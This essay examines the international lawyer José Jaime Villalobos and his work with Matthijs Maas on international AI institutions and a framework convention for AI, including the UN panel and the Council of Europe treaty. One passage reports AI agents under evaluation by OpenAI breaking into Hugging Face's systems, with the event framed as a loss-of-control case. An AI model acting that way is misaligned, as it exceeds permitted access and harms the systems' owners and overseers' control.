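# José Jaime Villalobos: Career and Work on International AI Governance

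## Who is José Jaime Villalobos, and how did this international lawyer come to work on AI?

José Jaime Villalobos is a Costa Rican international lawyer who studies how treaties and international institutions could govern advanced AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose systems and narrow systems that outperform people at important tasks. His main post is Multilateral Governance Lead at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. According to his FLI staff biography, *José Jaime Villalobos*, his research and advocacy there focus mainly on building a new international governance regime for AI.

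Villalobos became known in the field through his earlier work as International Law and Policy Fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank on legal questions about AI. His two main publications are a 2023 review of possible international AI institutions, written with his colleague Matthijs Maas, and a chapter on whether a framework convention (a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements) could govern AI. He now has a looser tie to LawAI, whose current profile lists him as a research affiliate, a title he also holds at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

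### Education and early career

Villalobos took a BA at the Universidad de Costa Rica. He then studied for an LLM (a master's degree in law) at Cambridge, specialising in international law, on a Chevening Scholarship from the British government. He also has a PhD in international law from Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. His employers' biographies give no years for these degrees, and the subject of his thesis is unknown. He probably finished the PhD after the summer of 2021, because LawAI's fellowship entry for that summer, *José Jaime Villalobos*, lists only the Cambridge LLM, while the later biographies all add the doctorate.

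Between and around his degrees, he worked in government, academia, private practice and non-profit organisations, but the biographies do not name his employers. His only publicly documented early role is at the *Costa Rican Journal of International Law*, which he co-founded and edited. The Costa Rican association of international law publishes the journal in Spanish as the *Revista Costarricense de Derecho Internacional*. Its founding year is uncertain because library records date the publication from 2014 but label the first issue 2012.

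By August 2014 Villalobos was running the *Revista Costarricense de Derecho Internacional*, the journal of the Asociación Costarricense de Derecho Internacional. Its second issue (2014) lists him as director under his full name, José Jaime Villalobos Ruiz. In the opening presentation, which he signed, he thanked the small circle of Costa Rican jurists who work on international law and pointed to an article by a Peruvian student as an example of the space the journal wanted to give to young lawyers. The issue, which does not mention AI, is a fair sample of what occupied international lawyers in the country at the time. It has a long interview with Sergio Ugalde Godínez, who represented Costa Rica in three border disputes with Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice, and an article on how Costa Rica's constitutional court ranks human rights treaties against the constitution.

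Villalobos was no longer director by June 2017, when Édgar Méndez Zamora, a member of the 2014 editorial board, held the position. The journal continued after the change, and the Asociación Costarricense de Derecho Internacional's *Lineamientos para contribuciones* (2023), a set of guidelines for contributors, belongs to its eleventh issue.

### From court cases to AI

Villalobos came to AI through the field of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In 2021 he joined the summer research fellowship of the Legal Priorities Project, which later became LawAI. Researchers at Harvard had founded the organisation in late 2019 to do legal research that would reduce existential risk and benefit future generations. AI was one of several subjects it covered, and in 2022 its staff and prize-winners were writing about extreme climate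 change, legal protection for future generations, and ways for regulators to include catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis.

Villalobos began the fellowship by studying the limits of collective decision-making about existential risks. His conclusions are unknown, but the subject would naturally interest an international lawyer because every country gains when someone reduces a global risk, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Later that summer he turned to impact litigation, which means bringing court cases to change law or policy beyond the dispute itself. He later continued that project as a research fellow.

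In a call for interview subjects, the Legal Priorities Project announced that it was building a team to use litigation, a method that had worked for other causes, against existential risk, and that it first wanted to find out whether litigation could reduce the danger from pandemics and other biological threats. It sought people who knew the main sources of biological risk, knew which measures would improve preparedness, or had experience with this kind of litigation, inside or outside the United States. The project issued the call in its own name, and it is not known whether Villalobos was involved.

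As proof of concept, the call cited research on climate cases. The cumulative number worldwide had doubled in six years, and 58% of those outside the United States had outcomes favourable to climate goals.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The doubled total means that six years brought as many new cases as all the years before, which shows only that campaigners like the method. The 58% is closer to a measure of success, but it leaves out the United States, and a win in court does not necessarily reduce emissions. The analogy is also imperfect. Climate claimants can point to measured warming, companies with known emissions and often a target that a government has already adopted. Someone suing over a pandemic that has not happened, or an AI system that nobody has built yet, has much less to show a judge, and many courts will not hear a case without a concrete injury. The call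 presented the question as open, which seems right.

Villalobos finished his internal report on long-term impact litigation in 2022, and its findings are not public. According to the Legal Priorities Project's review of its work that year, Laurens Prins, its Head of Legal Strategies, surveyed biosecurity experts about the most promising legal interventions and began writing up the results for internal use.

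That year the project also hired Villalobos as International Law and Policy Fellow. It is unclear whether this was a new job or a new title for the research fellowship he already held. The project also hired Maas in 2022, as Senior Research Fellow in Law and AI. The organisation had the equivalent of only 3.6 full-time researchers and spent about $1.1 million that year, so each hire had some influence on what it could study. The project studied, among other questions, which existing rules of international law address existential risk and what those rules oblige states to do.

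For 2023, the project planned to make AI risk more central to its research, a shift that had started the year before, and to write more for policymakers and less for academic journals. Villalobos published his first major work on AI, the review with Maas, that same year. His own account of why he turned to AI is not on record, but the change probably came mostly from being an international lawyer at an organisation that was moving towards AI, with a new colleague who already specialised in it.

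The Legal Priorities Project was renamed the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) after it drew up those plans, though the exact date is unknown. An apparently older version of LawAI's profile page, *José Jaime Villalobos*, lists him as a research affiliate, doesn't mention FLI, and describes his work as advocating for the reduction of global catastrophic risk through international law and impact litigation. The current version lists his FLI post first and replaces "impact litigation" with "policy".

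The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *José Jaime Villalobos* was probably written between the two jobs, since it gives the LawAI fellowship as his most recent post and leaves out FLI. It describes him as lead author of a forthcoming book on legal principles for AI governance. It also lists him as a member of a network of experts who advised the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence but did not sit on it.

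### Treaties, non-binding instruments and international organisations

Almost everything Villalobos has proposed for AI depends on a few concepts from public international law. One is the treaty, a written agreement between states that binds only the states that join it. No world legislature can impose a treaty on a state that stays out.

Joining a treaty takes several steps, as with Costa Rica's accession to the UN convention on contracts for the international sale of goods. Méndez Zamora described the treaty in the Asociación Costarricense de Derecho Internacional's *Revista Costarricense de Derecho Internacional* (2017). It dates from 1980, and representatives of ten countries worked on the text. Two earlier treaties on the subject had won little support because many lawyers thought they relied too heavily on European legal concepts. In January 2017, Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly passed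 a law approving accession. The government then had to deposit a formal document of accession, and the convention would take effect for Costa Rica about a year after that.

By then the convention had 85 member states. India and the United Kingdom had helped to write it, but neither had ratified it. Countries that help negotiate a treaty are not obliged to join it, and a treaty on AI would have the same problem with any country that hosts leading AI developers.

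Once a state has joined a treaty, it must perform its obligations in good faith, a principle called *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty about treaties, a state may not use its domestic law to excuse a breach.

The journal's 2014 issue carried an unsigned editorial about a case in which Costa Rica had tested both rules. The country's constitutional court banned in vitro fertilisation in 2000. In November 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Costa Rica had violated the American Convention on Human Rights, and it ordered ten measures of reparation. Almost two years later, by the editorial's count, the state had carried out five and taken concrete steps on three more. But the legislature had still not passed a law to regulate the treatment, so in practice the ban remained. The editorial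 argued from Article 27 that neither a slow legislature nor a lack of political agreement could justify the delay.

The court had few ways to compel compliance. It could demand reports, call the parties to a hearing and, in the end, report the failure to the General Assembly of the Organization of American States. In other cases it had recently taken up to seven years to issue a decision on compliance, and even then had only kept the matter open and told the state to comply. A treaty obligation can therefore be legally binding and still go unperformed for years, even in a system with a standing court and identifiable victims.

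A non-binding instrument is a declaration, recommendation or set of principles that states endorse without a legal duty to follow it. States often prefer this form because it is usually quicker to agree on and leaves them free to change course. Breaking such a commitment may harm a government's reputation somewhat, but it does not breach international law. In 2022, the Legal Priorities Project did research for policy efforts including the UN Declaration on Future Generations, which is non-binding.

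The distinction is less clear in practice, because a document with no legal force can restate duties that are legally binding. The Legal Priorities Project expected another text it worked on, the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, to bring together existing international obligations that bear on existential risk, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI.

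Treaties can also create organisations, and their texts set out what the new body may do, who sits on it and usually who pays for it. The *Final Act of the Conference of Plenipotentiaries* on the conservation of Atlantic tuna contains an example. Its first article defines the convention's area as the whole Atlantic and the adjacent seas. The governments then protected their own legal claims before they set up a common body. The second article provides that nothing in the text affects their claims over territorial waters or the reach of their jurisdiction over fisheries, and in the third they agree to establish and maintain a commission for the conservation of Atlantic tunas.

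An organisation of this kind has only the powers its members give it. Some can only collect data and make recommendations, while others can inspect facilities or settle disputes. Not every international body needs a treaty. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI was created without one, so it was much faster to set up and no government had to follow its recommendations.

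## What did the 2023 review with Matthijs Maas find about international AI institutions?

Matthijs Maas, the review's first author and Villalobos's colleague at the Legal Priorities Project, studies how global institutions cope with new technology. Oxford University Press published his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* in 2025. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, he lists among its questions what functions international institutions might serve for AI, and how the options extend beyond "the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. His 2023 review with Villalobos had already set out a range of such options.

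Maas and Villalobos (2023) recount in *International AI Institutions* that several governments and international organisations, along with many of the leading AI companies, had recently come out in favour of a new international body for AI. OpenAI's leaders wanted an authority that could inspect systems and limit their deployment. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, wanted the UN to have a treaty drafted. It was hard to tell how far such plans agreed.

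### Sorting proposals by function

Maas and Villalobos first distinguished five ways to govern AI across borders. A country can regulate AI at home and rely on the effects abroad, for example when its export controls on chips limit what other countries can build. States can also apply existing international law, adapt existing organisations, create a new institution modelled on an older one, or design a new institution from scratch. The review deals mainly with new institutions modelled on older ones.

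Villalobos and Maas thought a new body might suit the stakes and technical features of advanced AI better than an existing one. But they warned that creating a new body would not necessarily be easier, because states had come to prefer extending existing norms and organisations, and the United States was moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

They then grouped the proposals by the job each institution would do. Names are a poor guide to this. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an "International AI Organisation" that would be a discussion forum in a neutral country and begin with non-binding standards. Trager and others used nearly the same name for a body that would certify whether each country's AI rules met international standards, with trade barriers against countries that failed.

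Maas and Villalobos covered 49 proposals, 35 existing or past institutions that other writers had often used as examples, and 24 that they thought deserved more attention. They also counted informal groups such as the G7 as institutions. They did not rank the models and left the question of which ones work to later research.

### The seven models

Scientific consensus-building gives governments a shared account of the facts without prescribing policy. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Kemp and others proposed an AI counterpart that would track and forecast progress, with a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues. Roberts objected that the field was too young, since the IPCC had followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. Bak-Coleman and others added that companies often restrict access to the data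 researchers would need.

Political consensus-building and norm-setting helps states move closer to agreement on how to respond to a problem they already recognise. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, does this for AI through non-binding principles. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's forum also falls into this category. The main difficulty is deciding which countries to include. A forum open to all of them may be slow and agree only on the little that every member can accept, while a small club can move faster but may leave out an important country, such as China.

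Institutions that coordinate policy and regulation align national rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards for aviation, and the certification body that Trager and others proposed would do something similar for AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) identified three problems with such a body: standards take a long time to write, states may see no reason to join, and it is hard to decide which AI systems the rules should cover.

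Institutions that enforce standards or restrictions go further, trying to stop a dangerous technology from being built or spread through bans, licences, export controls and inspections. The IAEA is the standard example. The campaign group PauseAI proposed an agency whose approval developers would need before deploying a model or starting a training run above a certain size. Most critics object to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Howard worried instead that central control over advanced AI would entrench the companies already in the lead and favour malicious actors willing to steal models.

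The review's examples of institutions for stabilisation and emergency response include the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the financial system. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board that would coordinate national regulators and could block uploads of very dangerous models. Maas and Villalobos found few proposals of this kind and hardly any criticism of them, so they raised their own objection that an international response may come too late once a dangerous system is in use.

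International joint research pools money and talent, as the European particle physics laboratory CERN does. Miotti's plan for AI went much further. A single international facility would do all the most advanced AI development, and a global moratorium would bar everyone else from developing AI above a set amount of computing power. Ho and colleagues considered a more modest safety laboratory, but worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the systems, and that models might leak. Kaushik and Korda doubted that any "Manhattan Project" for AI safety could work, because the original had one clear goal and safety researchers disagree about theirs.

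The last model is an institution that distributes benefits and access, as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does for immunisation in poorer countries. Stafford and Trager argued that a country with a clear lead in AI could share the technology with countries far behind if they agreed to stay out of the race. The leader would keep its position, and the others would get access they could not have won by competing. But the same system may be both useful and dangerous, so sharing it also spreads the risk.

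The criticisms in the review are less independent than they look, because for four of the seven models an important objection comes from Ho and colleagues, who were pointing out weaknesses in their own designs. The models for political consensus and emergency response attracted few critics, probably more because people had written little about them than because the models were strong.

### What would an "IAEA for AI" do?

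An "IAEA for AI" would combine several of these functions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes the IAEA's three main tasks as developing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting nuclear activities, and promoting research and access to nuclear technology. In the review's terms, these are coordination, enforcement and the distribution of benefits. Maas and Villalobos also pointed to the agency's 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which adds an emergency function.

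People who use the label want different parts of this package. The OpenAI leaders' proposal was mostly about inspections and limits on deployment. The Elders also wanted poorer countries to share the benefits. Chesterman's agency would draw up safety standards, give early notice of emergencies, and maintain a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and on AI that nobody could control or contain. Nindler borrowed language from the IAEA's founding statute and would let the UN Security Council back enforcement with military force in extreme cases.

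The tasks support one another because a state has more reason to accept inspections if membership also brings access to a valuable technology. In Belfield's version, only countries whose AI regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

The analogy weakens when inspectors have to measure something. They can count centrifuges and test for traces of fissile material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Belfield's answer is to monitor model training, which needs a huge, visible data centre. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers.

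This works well for the largest training runs but does less to control what comes after them. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them. Ho and colleagues also cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in four years, and an inspector watching only the biggest data centres would miss it. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

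Another problem is how slowly the IAEA gained its powers. It was founded in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, but it took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Additional Protocol, which strengthened its powers of verification, followed in 1997 and is still voluntary, so the states that cause the most concern can refuse the most intrusive inspections. Belfield calls the agency remarkably successful and cites the review in support, although Maas and Villalobos dwell more on this slow development in their main text.

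People also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress the limits of the idea, and many authors advise against copying any single institution. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive. Stewart, whom the review cites, preferred to borrow something narrower, the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme. An AI version would avoid some of the difficulty because nobody would have to measure what a model can do.

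### Seven models or four?

Ho and colleagues had published their own scheme in July 2023. The eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, so some of them worked for companies that the proposed institutions would oversee. They listed eight functions and grouped them into four possible institutions. These match five of the seven models:

| Model in the 2023 review | Nearest of the four institutions |
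|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project |
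| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The main difference is that Maas and Villalobos separate writing standards from enforcing them. This seems the better choice, because states will accept common standards long before they accept foreign inspectors, and a single category for both obscures that difference. Their list also covers emergencies. The closest equivalent in the other scheme is a suggestion that the Frontier AI Collaborative could use its own systems to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

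But Ho and colleagues go deeper into each design. For instance, they suggest that members could get other states to join by restricting imports of AI from countries without certification, much as states keep out flights from places that lack ICAO certification.

### The missing treaty design

Maas and Villalobos concluded that most proposals were vague and did not specify the features an institution would need. They also found significant gaps in research on AI treaty design. Open questions included how reciprocity affects member states' behavior, how to settle disputes between them, and whether framework conventions with later protocols achieve their goals. Villalobos took up the last question in his chapter on framework conventions. A 2025 paper on a conditional AI treaty cites the review.

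Proposals for an IAEA-like body are still vague. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which draws on the seven models, lists three things they still have to specify, all of which governments would have to negotiate: what inspectors would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response would escalate.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN now has one body for scientific consensus-building, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and one for political consensus-building, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments created both in August 2025 through a General Assembly resolution rather than a treaty, which fits the trend away from treaties that the review warned about. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI helped bring them about.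 Villalobos had belonged to the advisory body's network of experts, but his part in the outcome is unknown.

The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI completed their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and released it on 1 July 2026. The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

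In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compared the UN's AI panel with the IPCC. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment and governments approve its summaries, while the AI panel reports every year and is meant to work free of government influence. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a limited role, but richer countries opposed it. The resolution did not settle the panel's rules of procedure. Four of the panel's forty experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

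Roberts's objection that the field was too young did not prevent the creation of a panel, but it may still apply to the quality of the panel's work. The experts summarise existing research, and a yearly cycle leaves less time for review. Politics is also a concern. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. His criticism is about wording and does not show that any government distorted the findings.

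The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three scholars compared the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Delegations said very little about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Access to the technology was the recurring theme. Critics of broad forums had predicted roughly this outcome, although one meeting is limited evidence. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

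The UN has also begun to act on access. At the Dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to build countries' AI capacity. Guterres is stepping down, so Hickok and colleagues expect the next Secretary-General to handle much of the follow-through. Money alone will not be enough. The panel's second thematic brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them.

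International coordination of AI regulation remains patchy. The G7, the G20 and the OECD each work on it among their members, and ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of government AI safety institutes, but none of these groups can bind every country. The UN has no laboratory of its own for joint research, and no international agency inspects AI developers or can stop a training run.

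Nobody has built an international emergency service for AI either, though an incident in summer 2026 might have called for one. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its assessment on 21 September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But the panel's role is to assess evidence, and it has no power to coordinate a response during an incident. The IAEA's 1986 convention requires a state to promptly warn others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, but governments have no comparable worldwide duty for AI.

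## Could a framework convention govern AI?

Villalobos and Maas asked in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* whether a framework convention would suit AI better than a set of separate treaties. They wrote the paper, with Villalobos as first author this time, to help fill the gap in treaty design that their review had found.

Their work is a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, edited by Hacker, Engel and colleagues (2026). A bookseller's listing gave 25 August 2026 as the hardback's publication date. The text is about two years older. It cites a source they consulted on 30 August 2024, so they finished it no earlier than that, but it does not mention the UN's scientific panel or Global Dialogue, which came a year later.

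### A treaty in two steps

Villalobos and Maas define framework conventions as generally multilateral, law-making treaties that set up a two-step process. States first agree on duties and implementation mechanisms in outline, and later specify them in protocols, which usually only members of the convention can join. "Law-making" means that each member must perform its duties whatever the other members do.

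The duties set in the first step are vague but legally binding. If a convention obliges its members to take "measures" against a problem, that duty binds them as soon as the convention enters into force, even if they have not yet agreed what the measures should be.

A framework convention normally has at least three kinds of clause. They set objectives for the convention and the agreements that will follow it, make broad commitments, and create bodies to keep the process going. These bodies are usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties (COP), a regular meeting of all the member states. Many other treaties have similar clauses, but the negotiators of a framework convention deliberately leave questions essential to its aims for later agreements.

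Under the piecemeal approach, states regulate one part of a problem as it stands when they negotiate, and create no mechanism for follow-up agreements. A stand-alone ban on autonomous weapons would be an example. If a different danger from AI appeared five years later, governments would have to start again with a new treaty and perhaps a different group of countries.

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

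The two steps came in quick succession for the ozone layer. States concluded the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. It obliged them to take appropriate measures against activities likely to damage the ozone layer and to cooperate on research, but it did not require them to cut any particular chemical. It also created a COP that could adopt protocols.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added numerical limits. Members had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels and halve it before the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and it let members tighten the cuts by a vote that bound all of them, without a new round of ratifications.

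Other framework conventions took much longer to produce binding detail, as the dates that Villalobos and Maas give for climate and biodiversity show.

| Framework convention (in force) | Later agreement (in force) | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, ozone (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | Under 4 months |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
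| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol (2003) | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol (2014) | 21 years |

AI probably has more in common with the slow cases. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell substitutes. Advanced AI also has few leading developers, but they have no obvious substitute to sell, and governments disagree about which systems are dangerous. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so the protocol with the hard duties is likely to be difficult to agree on as well.

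### What a wide scope costs

The main attraction of a framework convention is that countries with different priorities can join it. Villalobos and Maas feared that countries would otherwise create two rival AI treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on a treaty about the safety of AI models, with limits light enough to protect their lead. Countries of the Global South, perhaps organised by China, might respond with a treaty that emphasised shared benefits and strict duties to reduce risk. A single convention could include general commitments on both safety and shared benefits, and leave the details to later negotiations. Joining would also guarantee each country a place in those negotiations.

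The drawback is that the duties may be too vague to change what anyone does. General duties usually set a minimum and leave governments free to go further. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for instance, lists tax and price policies that states may use and allows them to take other measures. But a reluctant government can do only the minimum. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly blames slow cuts in greenhouse gas emissions on the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations.

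They propose a hybrid convention, with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones on other issues. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, has detailed rules on moving waste across borders but left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol. Its record suggests that a hybrid secures what states agree on at the start but does little to guarantee the rest. States adopted the protocol in 1999, and more than two decades later it still had too few ratifications to enter into force.

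Timing involves another trade-off. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to control once it is established, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed AI treaty written in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades because multilateral treaties are so difficult to amend. Protocols added later could draw on better science. However, Villalobos and Maas accept that some harms from AI may arrive sooner than those from climate change, or be harder to repair, so waiting may be too dangerous.

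To reduce the delay, they suggest that the convention list protocols its members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, while leaving room for others. This would give the COP an agenda, but members could meet their duty to negotiate without ever agreeing on a protocol. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament since 1970, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

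Framework conventions also tend to leave implementation to protocols, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty put the duty to accept safeguards in its own text. Villalobos and Maas want an existing or new institution to verify compliance with an AI convention from the start. If states refuse, the convention could begin with a basic system that the COP would develop without a protocol. This is probably their most useful proposal. The votes under the Montreal Protocol show that members can tighten rules without sending every change back to their legislatures, if the original treaty gives them that power.

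Finally, a state may ratify the convention but refuse any protocols it finds burdensome. If each state joins a different set of protocols, the single regime begins to fragment again. Villalobos and Maas also warn that the convention could create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and draw attention away from better solutions.

Villalobos and Maas propose economic incentives to keep states in the convention. Members could make access to their markets depend on compliance with standards for managing risk, or reserve certain benefits of AI for states that meet their obligations. They say research has shown that such links make treaties more effective, and cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others. That study found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except for agreements on trade and finance. This suggests that economic interests matter, but the study did not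 test whether adding trade incentives to a safety treaty makes it more effective.

The incentives would also have the least effect on the countries that matter most. A small country may accept inspections in return for access to chips or models, but the United States and China have large markets and leading AI companies of their own. Each would mainly want to know that the other was also holding back. A typical framework convention is poorly suited to this, because each member's duties apply whatever the others do. A strict limit on AI development would probably need conditions closer to arms control, where one side's restraint depends on the other's.

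### What a hybrid might contain

Villalobos and Maas conclude that a framework convention "may be the most tractable and appropriate solution", but only as a hybrid that combines a wide scope with specific obligations and implementation mechanisms on issues where states already converge. In the closing pages they go further, saying that it might be the only tractable option and that states must accept that a global agreement is inevitable. Their arguments better support the conditional conclusion.

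Cass-Beggs and others had made the most similar proposal in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 discussion paper that called for states to adopt a convention quickly. Their convention would share the benefits of AI, reduce severe global risks and make sure decisions about the technology's future were legitimate, with a protocol on threats to public safety and security. Villalobos and Maas meant their chapter to complement it with more detail on treaty design.

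Neither they nor their chapter offers a draft treaty text. The following division is an illustration, based on the subjects and mechanisms they discuss:

| Subject | In the convention from the start | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI | A ban on a short list of systems and uses, which each state must enforce against companies | Additions to the list by a vote of the COP |
| Verification | Regular reports to an international body on the largest training runs | Inspections and technical monitoring |
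| Safety standards | A general duty to assess and reduce risks from advanced AI | A protocol on model testing, with a deadline for negotiations |
| Benefits | A general duty to widen access to AI | A protocol on funding and on access for states that comply |
| Emergencies | A national contact point in every member state | A protocol on warnings and joint responses |

What states already agree on determines how much could go into the middle column. Villalobos and Maas point to UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, in which governments supported AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", respects human rights and benefits everyone. They also see growing support for prohibitions. Their suggested red lines include highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or would be very easy to misuse.

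The evidence for agreement on those red lines is thin. The chapter cites a paper on American and Chinese views of extreme AI risks, the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and a 2017 open letter about autonomous weapons. None of these commits governments worldwide to stop building the most capable general-purpose systems. Companies already sell AI agents that plan over many steps, so a ban on long-range planning would affect existing products. Even the agreement on human rights looks weaker after the first Global Dialogue, where the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China omitted human rights. Governments agree most easily on general wording, but the other parts of the hybrid need more agreement.

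### The Council of Europe's convention

A framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The think tank GPPi (2026) sees it as an important move from voluntary principles to enforceable global standards.

Villalobos and Maas call the treaty a significant achievement but do not think it can fill the role they have in mind. It focuses less on the risks of the most advanced models, and most of its duties repeat existing international law. They also object to what they describe as exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and work done before a system is deployed.

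Membership is another problem, because countries outside the group entitled to sign need the unanimous consent of the existing parties to join. Many may not want to, since they had little part in the negotiations, which the European Commission and the United States dominated, according to GPPi. India has stayed out of the Council of Europe's earlier convention on cybercrime, and Brazil did so until 2022, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it.

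The objection about private actors is only partly right. Article 3 of the Council of Europe treaty covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. It also requires each member to "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors, in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Companies are therefore within its scope, though each state decides how to deal with them.

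Earlier drafts of the convention were stricter. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions and found that those of 2022 and early 2023 regulated private actors directly. The negotiators dropped this direct regulation in the July 2023 draft. The final text also lacks the individual rights in the early drafts, such as a right to human review.

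A state can now choose between applying the treaty's principles to private actors and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the treaty's explanatory report, voluntary measures may be enough and new legislation is not always necessary. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that two signatories, Norway and the EU, will apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act, while a third, Ukraine, prefers other measures. So Villalobos and Maas overstate the point when they write of an exception, but the treaty still allows a government to leave its AI companies mostly alone.

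Their argument is stronger on security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national security clause as a blanket exemption that applies whatever type of entity does the work. A company that builds AI for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the treaty. The treaty also exempts national defence. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition might cover an evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, depending on how it is interpreted.

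Stoyanova does not think abstract wording necessarily weakens the duties. Human rights law can give them content, and the treaty's principles can in turn help develop human rights standards. This is plausible in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other treaties when interpreting its own convention. A worldwide AI convention would have no comparable court, so it would depend much more on its COP and protocols.

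The treaty has progressed slowly. The Council of Europe's ministers asked for a study of a possible legal framework in May 2019. The study, published in December 2020, gave reasons for a framework convention much like those of Villalobos and Maas: detailed duties could be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join a general text. Negotiators finished the draft in March 2024.

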